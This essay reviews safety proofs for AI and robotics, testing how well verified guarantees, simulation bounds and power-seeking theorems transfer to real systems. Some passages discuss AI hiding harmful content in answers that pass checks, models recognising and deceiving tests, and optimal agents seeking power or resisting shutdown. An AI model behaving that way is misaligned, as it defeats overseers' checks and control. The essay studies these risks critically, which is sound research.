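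An AI could also hide something harmful in an answer that passes the check. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring two proofs, one that the answer meets the specification and another that no other answer does. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. Most practical tasks have many acceptable answers, and for those tasks Ammann proposes limiting how much information the choice between answers can carry. Neither approach helps if the specification permits a harmful answer.

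Dickson's last objection is that even a perfect proof describes a design, and a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine matches it. The chips might contain a manufacturing defect or a backdoor. Ammann suggests cryptographic certificates together with tamper-resistant hardware. That could work, but the hardware and its supply chain would then need checking too. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

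### Screening DNA

Both sides use DNA synthesizers as a central example. These machines make DNA to order, and somebody could use one to make part of a dangerous virus. One proposal would have the machines formally verify that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this asks for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". According to Hatfield-Dodds, about 40% of the RNA in the human body is unknown, and a proof would also require quantum chemistry far beyond anything available.

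Ammann answers with an overapproximation. One could guarantee that a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body. It would be enough to check each pair of a protein that the virus encodes and a protein on the surface of human cells. Each check involves a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anybody. The rule would also block some useful gene therapies, because they too must enter cells. Ammann would then store an antibody against each potentially dangerous protein and refuse to synthesize any sequence for which no antibody could be found.

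This example replaces an impossible calculation with a smaller one, though Ammann admits that even the smaller one is still too hard today. The smaller calculation is conservative only for harms that require entry into a cell by this route. Dalrymple and colleagues also want their screening system to reject sequences useful for making toxic chemicals, which can poison somebody without infecting any cells. The method must also never miss a real interaction between two proteins, which is a demanding standard for any model of chemistry.

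Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, has defended a more modest version. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to provably refuse all others. The proof would then only have to cover the list and the mechanism that enforces it, which is within reach of existing methods. The board would judge the biology, and its members could examine one sequence at a time. But researchers couldn't make anything new until the board had approved it.

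Omohundro's version is the more practical of the two because its transfer condition is short enough to check. Every sequence on the list must be harmless, and the machine must be unable to bypass the list.

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Ammann thinks the approach suits domains that scientists understand well and that aren't chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification as one method among several and broadly favours using AI to write verified software. They still disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI lies in domains that people can model.

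### Bugs in verified software

Verified software offers some evidence about where proofs fail in practice. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to find 16 bugs in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system lets several computers work together as one service and comes with a machine-checked proof. Some of the bugs crashed servers, some returned wrong results, and some invalidated the verification itself.

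Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, quotes the paper's finding that the bugs lay in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, and found none.

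According to the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a specification can be wrong by guaranteeing too little or too much, and it has to state, among other things, whether the system carries out each request at most once. Suppose a customer's computer sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again. If the specification doesn't rule out duplicates, a system that charges the customer twice still counts as correct.

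The paper contrasts the verified systems, in whose protocols the search found no bugs, with unverified systems that have known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), replying in the same discussion, objected that the fair comparison is with systems that engineers checked by other methods at the same cost. That is right for deciding how to spend a budget. But the eight-month search is still good evidence that the proofs were reliable, although it covers only three systems. The failures were in the premises, even though these concerned ordinary software such as operating systems and network code. A world model that includes people, weather or human cells would have many more premises that could fail.

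### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Machine-checked proofs used to take so much work that few projects attempted them. AI has greatly reduced that work. Murray used AI tools throughout the work on rounding, including to develop the proofs in the proof-checking language Rocq, and then audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. This is a sensible division of labour, because the proof checker can check every step of a proof but not whether the theorem is the one that somebody needed.

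A standard example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI could prove this quickly. To rule that program out, the specification also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

Smaller details can have the same effect. The proof-checking language Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. If a developer defines a vehicle's accident rate as accidents divided by trips, a vehicle that has made no trips has a rate of zero and provably meets any safety limit. Contradictory premises are worse, because anything follows from them. For example, a developer who assumes that a robot is both moving and stationary can prove any claim about it.

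People who spent months proving a statement had many chances to notice such mistakes in it. An AI that produces a proof overnight removes that accidental check. If the AI also writes the statement, the proofs that succeed may tend to be of weak statements, since those are usually easier to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI to translate ordinary mathematics into formal language, and treating a translation as correct if another AI can prove it and it helps to prove related results. The second requirement offers some protection, because a very weak statement is rarely useful in other proofs. But a statement can help with many later proofs and still omit the one case that matters for safety.

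Counting proofs doesn't reveal the problem either. In Levine's example, a tool proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. The tool also has a high pass rate, because its benchmark is full of short, formulaic problems, whereas the mathematician needs one difficult lemma.

AI can help with the statement as well as the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results, and Ammann suggests using it to look for surprising consequences of a single specification. For the sorting program, either method would quickly find an empty output for a list of three numbers, which anybody can see is wrong. For a specification of harm, somebody has to judge each case the AI finds and worry about the cases it misses.

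## Idealized machines in theorems about danger and impossibility

Theorems about the dangers of AI, like theorems about its safety, need conditions for applying them to real systems. Some describe machines with unlimited memory, while others model training as a wandering path or agents as perfect maximizers of reward. If a real system differs from the model in a way that matters to the proof, the alarming conclusion may not apply to it.

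### No program can check every agent

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever misbehaving. The proof uses the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

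An infallible safety checker cannot exist, because it could be used to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, we can write a control program that runs P one step at a time, keeps the factory robot still while P runs, and moves the robot with the door open if P stops. The robot misbehaves exactly when P stops, so checking the control program would determine whether P stops.

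The proof rules out a checker that handles every agent, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is uncheckable. The engineer's proof about the two-line robot program, for example, holds for all time. A checker can also decline to answer, as Lu and Yi's algorithm does when it returns "unresolved". If a factory runs only the programs that its checker approves, the checker must be right about those but can reject some safe programs. Developers can then write their programs to be easy to check.

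Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to such programs. The theorem is also meant for cases where an attacker has rewritten the agent, so the defender can't choose what to check. That is a good reason to study arbitrary agents, although a machine could still reject any program that comes without a proof, as long as the attacker can't disable this safeguard.

Turing's argument also requires unlimited memory. If a robot and its surroundings form a deterministic system with n bits of memory, the system has at most 2^n states and must eventually repeat one. A checker could run the system until it repeats a state, and would then have seen everything it will ever do. This is little help in practice, since even 300 bits allow about 10^90 states. But the obstacle is then the time required, not undecidability.

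### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi's own workaround is to check only the first H steps. Proposition 5 states that a randomized program can efficiently decide whether the probability of misbehaviour within H steps is exactly zero. The proposition assumes that the checker has a full description of the agent and its environment and can simulate both, and that H grows at most polynomially with the length of that description. The checker also adds random noise to each result, so that an audit reveals little about private data or model weights.

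The checker in the proof simulates many runs, averages the noisy results, and declares the agent safe if the average is below one quarter. An agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would usually pass, so the proof doesn't establish that an agent declared safe has a near-zero probability of misbehaviour.

Suppose an agent flips 100 coins and misbehaves only if they all land heads. No realistic number of simulations would reveal the problem. Whether the agent can misbehave is decidable, because a checker could try all 2^100 sequences of flips, but that would take far too long. Yao (2025) shows in *The Alignment Trap* that there is probably no general shortcut. Yao builds a policy from a logical formula so that the policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Nobody knows an efficient method that can tell, for any given formula, whether it is always true.

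Sampling can still support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent simulated runs of H steps contain no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate within H steps is below about one in 1,000. This bound is useful for a short task in a well-modelled environment, but it doesn't cover an agent that first misbehaves after step H.

### Can testing establish alignment?

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan bases a general argument on that gap. He compares an AI that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. The two behave identically until then. That date has passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Arvan concludes that no research can show which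 rule an AI has learned until it is too late, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of tests.

Arvan is right that such tests can't distinguish the two rules, just as a Bayesian guardrail's data can't distinguish "harm occurred" from "the system recorded harm" while the recorder works. But this doesn't make the dishonest rule likely. Someone who initially thought it a million times less probable than the honest one should still think so after the tests. Even an infinite number of dishonest rules doesn't by itself make dishonesty likely, since infinitely many probabilities can add up to one in a million.

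The argument also applies to Arvan's preferred remedy, which is to influence AI as societies influence people, through police, military and social practices. All evidence that deterrence works also comes from the past, so it fits the rule "obey until next year".

Arvan extends the claim to research on the inner workings of AI systems, where it is weaker. Two programs with identical outputs so far can have different code, and anyone who reads the robot's two lines can see that they contain no date. Researchers can't yet read a large neural network this completely, but the argument about finite data doesn't show that they never will.

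Arvan's better argument is that an AI with harmful goals has an incentive to hide them during tests. He reports that language models can recognize tests and sometimes deceive the people running them. How often training produces such goals is an empirical question, but his argument still shows that good behaviour in tests can't by itself rule out bad behaviour in situations the tests never reproduce, such as real control of critical infrastructure. Developers need a further reason to expect good behaviour there.

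### When almost no policy is safe

Yao's paper claims that training can't find a safe system. According to Theorem 5.1, the weights of robustly safe neural networks made of ReLU units, a common type, form a set of *Lebesgue measure zero*. Measure generalizes length, area and volume. A line has no area, so a dart thrown at random at a board has zero probability of landing exactly on a given line.

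The proof gives each network a safety margin and counts the network as robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. The next step is the claim that a small change to the weights can always push the margin below ε. But the proof also treats the margin as a continuous function of the weights, so if a network has a margin of 2ε, all sufficiently small changes leave its margin above ε. The network therefore sits inside a small ball of robustly safe networks, and that ball has positive volume. Even if there were an unsafe network arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe networks could still have positive volume, just as removing all the fractions from an interval of the number line leaves its length unchanged, although every part of the interval contains fractions.

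The paper's own experiment leads to the same conclusion. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a probability of causing harm below the chosen threshold of 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but if such policies had measure zero, a random sample would have zero probability of including even one.

A requirement can have measure zero if it demands an exact value, such as a weight of 0.5. Even then, the result depends on treating weights as real numbers. A 32-bit weight has finitely many possible values, so random sampling could produce exactly 0.5.

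If safe policies really were that rare, though, training would almost never reach one, by Theorem 5.2. Its premises are that the safe set has, roughly, at least two fewer dimensions than the space of weights, and that a training path starting outside such a set never enters it. The second premise is nearly the same as the conclusion. Yao justifies it with a theorem about generic paths, which implies, for example, that two curves drawn at random in a room will usually miss each other.

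Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, rather than moving them along a random curve. For example, suppose a model with two weights, x and y, is trained to minimize x² + y². The only perfect setting is (0, 0), a single point with no area. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies both weights by 0.8 at every step, so from any starting point, the model is about 70,000 times closer to (0, 0) after 50 steps.

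The same confusion affects the paper's counting arguments. If just one function of ten yes-or-no inputs is safe, it is one among about 10^308. But the function that checks whether most of the ten inputs are "yes" is also one among 10^308, and a programmer can write it in one line. Yao also estimates that finding a safe network with a million weights by sampling starting points would take about 2^1,000,000 attempts, which is a good argument against random search, but nobody proposes searching that way.

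Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system with the wrong goals will search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input, but it doesn't fix the theorems about what training produces.

The argument still supports the weaker claim that developers shouldn't expect safety unless something in the design or training favours it. Yao's result on rare disasters is more useful here because it concerns the information available during training. If a kind of disaster occurs once in a million cases, a developer needs about three million independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This limits what a system can learn from real accidents, although developers can also use simulated accidents or explicit rules.

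### Do optimal agents seek power?

Researchers have long suspected that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Others have replied that this attributes human instincts to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically. They fixed an environment, varied the reward, and worked out which actions were optimal for most rewards.

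*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a small version of the argument. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the player can die immediately or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
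| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal in four of the six arrangements, simply because there are more ways to survive. With 1,000 possible endings of different value, death would be best in one of every 1,000 arrangements.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless run. It applies when the agent can end up either shut down for good or in at least one other state where it can stay forever. Among all the ways of reassigning a reward function's values to different states, at least as many favour ending up elsewhere as favour ending up shut down. The theorem uses "most" in this sense, and it doesn't assume that the agent has a survival instinct.

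They also define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and the expectation is over possible reward functions. If every state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

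A move that leads to more power can be optimal for fewer rewards than its alternative. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other leads to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal for only a third of the rewards because it is a detour for the rest.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

The proved result concerns optimal policies and a count of reward functions, but the intended claim is that the AI systems people train will seek power over them. Turner and colleagues partly justify this step by calling optimal policies a reasonable formalization of "highly intelligent agents". But they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

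Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), aims to extend the theory to learned, real-world policies. Turner and Tadepalli attempt this by dropping the assumption of optimality. They require only that a decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that whenever its settings lead it to one set of outcomes, rearranging those settings leads it to a larger set instead. If there are n separate ways to do this, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set as the smaller one.

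This result covers far more systems, but "tend to seek power" can mean very little here. A player who chooses at random among the three Pac-Man outcomes also qualifies, since two of them involve survival. The result still counts possible settings, which developers don't choose at random.

Turner has also come to doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so an AI that has never been rewarded for thinking about seizing its reward button has no particular reason to seize it. Some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy under suitable conditions, and for those it would be fair to substitute an optimal policy for the trained one. Turner now regards optimal policies as a misleading way to think about alignment. In a 2021 AXRP interview, Turner had already taken the theorem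 to suggest that maximizing an objective may be the wrong way to design an advanced AI. This lesson applies to one kind of design and doesn't assume that every trained system is of that kind.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the counting itself by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there. A defender can reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and the original argument relied on that number. The defender needs a further premise, that real goals distinguish among many outcomes in the outside world but among few shutdown states. This premise is plausible,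 but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Thorstad adds that we learn little about a trained agent by rearranging its values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in principle have had those values swapped. It doesn't follow that this person nearly became a robber, and listing more crimes wouldn't mean they came any closer. Training may likewise make some rewards or goals far more likely than others.

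That is a strong objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that training reliably produces good values. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and reports that it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means to act. Turner and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify a good reward but may find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

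Thorstad also points out that power in the theorem means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. An agent can keep its options open without disempowering anyone, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense harms others. Their theorem does support the warning that a system may well have a reason to stay on if it plans competently towards a goal its designers chose without regard to shutdown, and being switched off would end its progress. The off-switch game supports the same warning about a robot that is certain of its objective.

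## When a guarantee survives the substitution

A theorem about a stand-in quantity can carry over to the real one in two ways. If the stand-in errs only in the *direction* of caution, it doesn't have to be accurate. Otherwise, it has to be close to the real quantity, and the guarantee then depends on *continuity*, *coverage* and *measurability* together.

### Direction: errors only towards caution

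Conservative substitutions, such as a cost that counts unsafe steps, meet the first condition. Engineers rely on that condition to verify machines that move continuously, because a computer can't check infinitely many positions one by one. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) explains how to replace such a machine with a finite model. Its running example is a unicycle that has to reach a goal in an area 50 units wide and 40 high while staying at least 5 units from an obstacle. Dividing each of the unicycle's two position coordinates and its heading into ten ranges gives 1,000 cells.

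The finite model is conservative if every real state lies in some cell and the model includes every move between cells that the unicycle could make. Each real path then has a matching path in the model, so if no path in the model breaks the safety rule, no real path does either.

Suppose a cell covers horizontal positions from 0 to 5 and headings from 0 to 36 degrees. The unicycle travels 2.5 units per step, at least 2 of them to the right. From position 1 it can still be in the cell after one step, while from position 4 it will have left. The model must allow both outcomes, so it also contains an impossible path that stays in the cell forever. This path can't hide a collision, but it blocks a proof that the unicycle ever reaches its goal. An engineer may delete the path only after proving that the real unicycle always leaves the cell, which here takes at most three steps.

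Peper and colleagues warn that inexperienced engineers often delete such behaviour without a proof. They also leave out parts of the state space or possible moves, or translate the safety rule carelessly. A correct translation has to count a cell as dangerous even if only part of it lies inside the danger zone.

A conservative model can still be useless. If every cell led to every other cell, the model would be conservative, but we could prove almost nothing with it, just as a sensor stuck on "open" would keep the robot still. Whether an overstatement is cautious depends on what the model describes. It is cautious to overstate what other drivers might do, but dangerous to overstate how well the car's own brakes work.

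### Continuity: small gaps cause small losses

If a substitution can err in either direction, the guarantee survives only if the errors are small and small errors cause little loss. The second condition is continuity, with a known constant relating the loss to the gap between the stand-in and the real quantity. The standard example in reinforcement learning is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds the error from calculating a policy's value in an estimated model of the world.

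Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right, but its transition probabilities are slightly wrong. For every state and action, the model puts at most ε of the probability on the wrong next states, where ε bounds the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the true one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead use the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute differences and is twice as large.

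Let D be the largest difference, over all states, between the policy's true value and its value in the model. A state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards agree, so any difference comes from that average, and it has two sources:

- The model uses the wrong probabilities. No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing ε of the probability changes the average by at most ε/(1 − γ).
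- The model has the wrong values for the next states, which changes the average by at most D.

Therefore D ≤ γ × (ε/(1 − γ) + D), and solving for D gives

D ≤ γε / (1 − γ)².

The square in the denominator makes the bound grow quickly with the planning horizon. With ε = 0.001:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible value | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulation lemma | 9.9 | 999 |
| Lobel and Parr's bound | 9.0 | 500 |
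| Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | 18 | 999.5 |

At γ = 0.999, the classic lemma is practically vacuous. Lobel and Parr trace this to a flaw in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh ε of probability at every step until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. After t steps this share is at least (1 − ε)^t, the same expression that Dalrymple and colleagues use for world models. The resulting bound is

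D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

No better bound is possible in general, because this one holds with equality when a machine earns 1 at every step forever but the model gives it a chance ε of breaking down permanently at each step.

The last row of the table covers an agent that uses the model to choose a policy. The model's value estimate might be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one, so the agent can lose up to twice the error in these estimates. At γ = 0.999, this bound is again almost all the value available. Accuracy of 99.9% at each step therefore guarantees very little about a plan that extends a thousand steps ahead.

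*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, a world model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking will put some pair in the wrong order. This holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best. But the mistakes may be small, and the paper calculates a "safe horizon" within which they must be small. For ε = 0.001, the safe horizon is about 32 steps if the designer can tolerate mistakes of one point. Within it, the model never rates one policy more than a point above another that is really more than a point better.

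Some quantities aren't continuous. According to *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the probability of ever reaching a given state is guaranteed to change continuously with the transition probabilities only if the set of possible transitions stays the same or the process never returns to an earlier state. Suppose a robot tips over with probability p at each step and otherwise carries on. If p is one in a billion, the robot is certain to tip over eventually. An engineer who estimates p as zero, an error of only a billionth, would conclude that it never will. KL divergence made a similar jump in the trusted coin example.

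A time limit restores continuity in the robot's case, since the chance of tipping over within 1,000 steps is only about one in a million. Even then, the guarantee is useful only if the constant is known and reasonably small. The constant in Lang and colleagues' robustness theorem for human beliefs can be so large that the theorem is little help.

### Coverage: accuracy where the optimizer goes

The simulation lemma assumes that the model is accurate in every state and for every action. Developers usually measure a model's average error on data, which can be tiny even if the model is completely wrong about something important.

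Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a junction and plans with γ = 0.99. Its model correctly predicts that the main aisle leads to work that earns 0.9 per step. The model also predicts that a shortcut leads to work that earns 1 per step, but the floor of the shortcut has collapsed, and a robot that goes there falls in and never earns anything again. The model is right about everything else.

| Route | Value in the model | True value |
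|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Shortcut | 99 | 0 |

If the shortcut makes up one step in 100,000 of the training data, the model's average error is 0.00001. The planner still compares 89.1 with 99, takes the shortcut, and loses everything, while a robot that chose its route at random would fall in only half the time. Putting the average error into the simulation lemma would therefore give the false bound that the value of any policy is off by at most 0.1.

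The mistake is to average over the wrong states. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), the lemma weights each error by how often the policy under evaluation visits that state and takes that action. The robot takes the shortcut once, and the model's error there is 1, so the bound is 1 × γ/(1 − γ) = 99, which equals the true error. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a similar lemma that counts the visits the policy makes inside the model. A developer can run the model before deployment to see where the policy goes, but someone still has to find out how accurate the model is there. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the average error on training data, but it adds a second term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data.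 That term would be large in the warehouse.

Optimizers create this problem because they choose plans for their predicted value, and it happens even when no single error is large. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the plan that looks best is overrated by about 3.2 on average. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a planner chooses a string of L binary digits. The model is right about every string except the all-zeros string, which it overrates, and the planner always picks it. With L = 20, random digits would produce that string about once in a million attempts, so random testing would probably miss the error.

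A model can also be too pessimistic about an option. In another example from the same paper, a safe action succeeds half the time, and an alternative succeeds 90% of the time, but the model predicts 10% for the alternative. The agent always takes the safe action, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake, even though its model is perfectly accurate about everything it does. Accuracy on an agent's own behaviour therefore supports a claim about how well the agent will do, but not that it has chosen the best policy. The first claim is usually more important for safety.

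It is less clear how strongly planners exploit their models in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners that follow gradients through a learned model with planners that sample many plans and keep good ones. All the planners overestimated their returns by similar amounts, although a gradient-based planner might be expected to find the model's errors more efficiently. The overestimates ranged from 2.05 to 2.19 for ten-step plans and from 2.41 to 2.56 for thirty-step plans. The purely gradient-based planner overestimated least at ten steps and most at twenty and thirty. The paper attributes the shared overestimation mainly to how the researchers had trained the estimate of long-term value. The tasks were small simulations with short plans, so a stronger optimizer with a longer horizon could still exploit its model more.

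Developers can meet the coverage condition by bounding the error everywhere, or by keeping the system in places where they have checked the model. A third approach is to make the model pessimistic. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a method called MOReL turns any transition that the model is very uncertain about into a dead end. In the warehouse, the robot would then take the main aisle instead of the shortcut. This replaces the coverage condition with one about the direction of the error, and it works only if the model's estimated uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong. If the model were wrong about the shortcut but its estimated uncertainty there were low, the robot would still drive into the hole.

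### Measurability: somebody can estimate the gap

The last condition is that somebody can estimate the gap in the real system. Without that estimate, a constant and a bound over all states are no use. The Bayesian bound on harm fails this condition because nobody can look up the prior probability of the true theory.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, estimated the gap between three simple equations of motion for a TurtleBot and Gazebo, a detailed simulator that includes random noise. The TurtleBot is a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and they used the equations to design its controller. An earlier version of their method ignored the noise, and the controller it produced hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs.

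The new method runs the simulator 1,000 times for each combination of a sampled state and a motor command, and compares the average result with the equations. It adds an allowance to the difference to cover states between the sampled ones. The controller treats the total as a disturbance that could push the robot in any direction. Collecting the data took about 8.7 hours. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from one starting position, so the collision rate from there is probably below about 0.3%.

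The theorem covers less than the experiment suggests. It guarantees, with a stated confidence of about 96%, only that the robot's *expected* trajectory avoids the obstacles. A robot that veered into the left wall in half its runs and the right wall in the other half would have an expected trajectory straight down the middle of the corridor. The proof also limits the chance of a measurement error at each state separately, but a controller needs the bound to hold at every state it passes through. Finally, Sangeerth and colleagues measure the gap between the equations and a simulator. They assume the simulator closely matches reality and leave measuring the gap with real-world data to future work.

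*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) presents a method that estimates the gap between a simulator and the hardware, adds that gap to the simulator as uncertainty, and verifies controllers against the modified simulator. The researchers then ran the controllers on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots, and on a four-legged robot, and all the demonstrations succeeded.

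The verification takes the worst result in a set of random trials and applies the same kind of inference as for the failure-free simulations of an agent's first H steps. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the chance that a new trial will be worse than all N earlier trials is at most ε. This holds only if the new trial comes from the same source as the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that will keep doing the same task in the same room, but for more capable AI systems it is open to Arvan's objection that tests never reproduce some situations.

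### Adding up the errors of a simulation

Two recent frameworks are meant to include such gaps in the guarantee itself. The first comes from *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) and covers robots, self-driving cars and other AI systems with a physical body. The paper describes proving such systems safe in every situation as impractical. It proposes proving instead that the probability of failure is below a threshold θ, such as one failure per 10,000 items for a robot that handles objects.

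Their first theorem gives a sufficient condition:

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + system gap + environment gap < θ.

The sampling error arises because the developer can run only a limited number of simulations. The system gap is the change in the failure rate when the real robot replaces the simulated one, and the environment gap is the further change when the real surroundings replace the simulated ones. The proof adds and subtracts the intermediate failure rates and takes absolute values, so errors cannot cancel out.

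Suppose a robot drops 20 items in a million simulated attempts, a rate of 2 in 100,000. The sampling error is about 1 in 100,000 and the threshold is 10 in 100,000, so the developer still has to show that the two gaps together add no more than 7 failures per 100,000 attempts.

This framework handles three of the conditions well. Its absolute values account for errors in either direction, each gap affects the bound one for one, and the gaps concern the situations the deployed system will encounter. It does less well on measurability. He and colleagues acknowledge that both gaps are hard to calculate and propose a research programme for doing so, which would compare simulated runs with real ones and estimate how much more often each situation occurs in reality than in the simulator. But the real data may contain no examples of a rare failure.

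He and colleagues also propose dividing the possible situations into a region that a developer can formally verify and a remainder to test statistically. If the verified region contains 99% of what the robot meets, every simulated attempt can come from the remaining 1%, which has the same effect as running a hundred times as many attempts across all situations. But the proof of their second theorem shows that this reduces only the sampling error. The system and environment gaps stay the same because situations in which the robot never fails contribute nothing to them. Verifying the region also requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, so the verification has its own transfer condition. They also accept that a software update can change the robot's behaviour so much that the developer has to repeat the whole verification.

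### Testing on unseen requirements

The second framework addresses goals that are hard to write down. A driving model can do well on average but badly in rare hazards, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single score with many separate requirements. Each requirement has its own measure of loss, distribution of cases and threshold. One might cover ordinary steering and another the risk of collision in hazardous situations. A system fails a requirement if its average loss exceeds the threshold, so excellent steering can't make up for failing the hazard test.

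Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call this approach *Aligned-PAC learning*, after "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, the standard theory of how well performance on examples carries over to new ones. They imagine drawing requirements at random from a large population. Developers train the system on some of them and then test whether it also meets others it has never encountered.

Their Theorem 4 shows how many tests this takes. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, and a developer wants to reject any system whose loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of requirements. Testing 600 fresh requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in all, gives such a system at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The number of tests doesn't depend on how large or complicated the system is, which makes the method practical for neural networks. However, the developer must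 finish the system before testing it. A developer who fails the tests, adjusts the system and tries again needs new requirements or a more careful analysis.

A separate theorem covers an algorithm that trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements that the model meets badly, trains another, and repeats. The resulting system picks one of the trained models at random each time somebody uses it. This mixture is very likely to meet every training requirement if some single model can meet them all with room to spare and the training method comes close to the best possible result for any weighting of the requirements.

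The second premise is hard to satisfy, and the theorem requires training many models. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it takes about 32,000 rounds, each of which produces a complete model. The guarantee also covers only the average over the mixture, so an individual model may fail a requirement that the mixture meets.

Both results are theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments. The validation theorem is more useful because it makes part of the coverage condition measurable, by testing a system on requirements that didn't influence its training. But it weights each requirement only by how often it is drawn from the population, so the 1% of requirements that a system is allowed to fail could include stopping for pedestrians.

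The guarantee also doesn't cover requirements outside the population. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a population that represents what people want. They suggest that an AI system could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might share blind spots with the system under test. If neither system represents some kind of harm, no requirement will cover it, and more tests from the same source won't reveal it.

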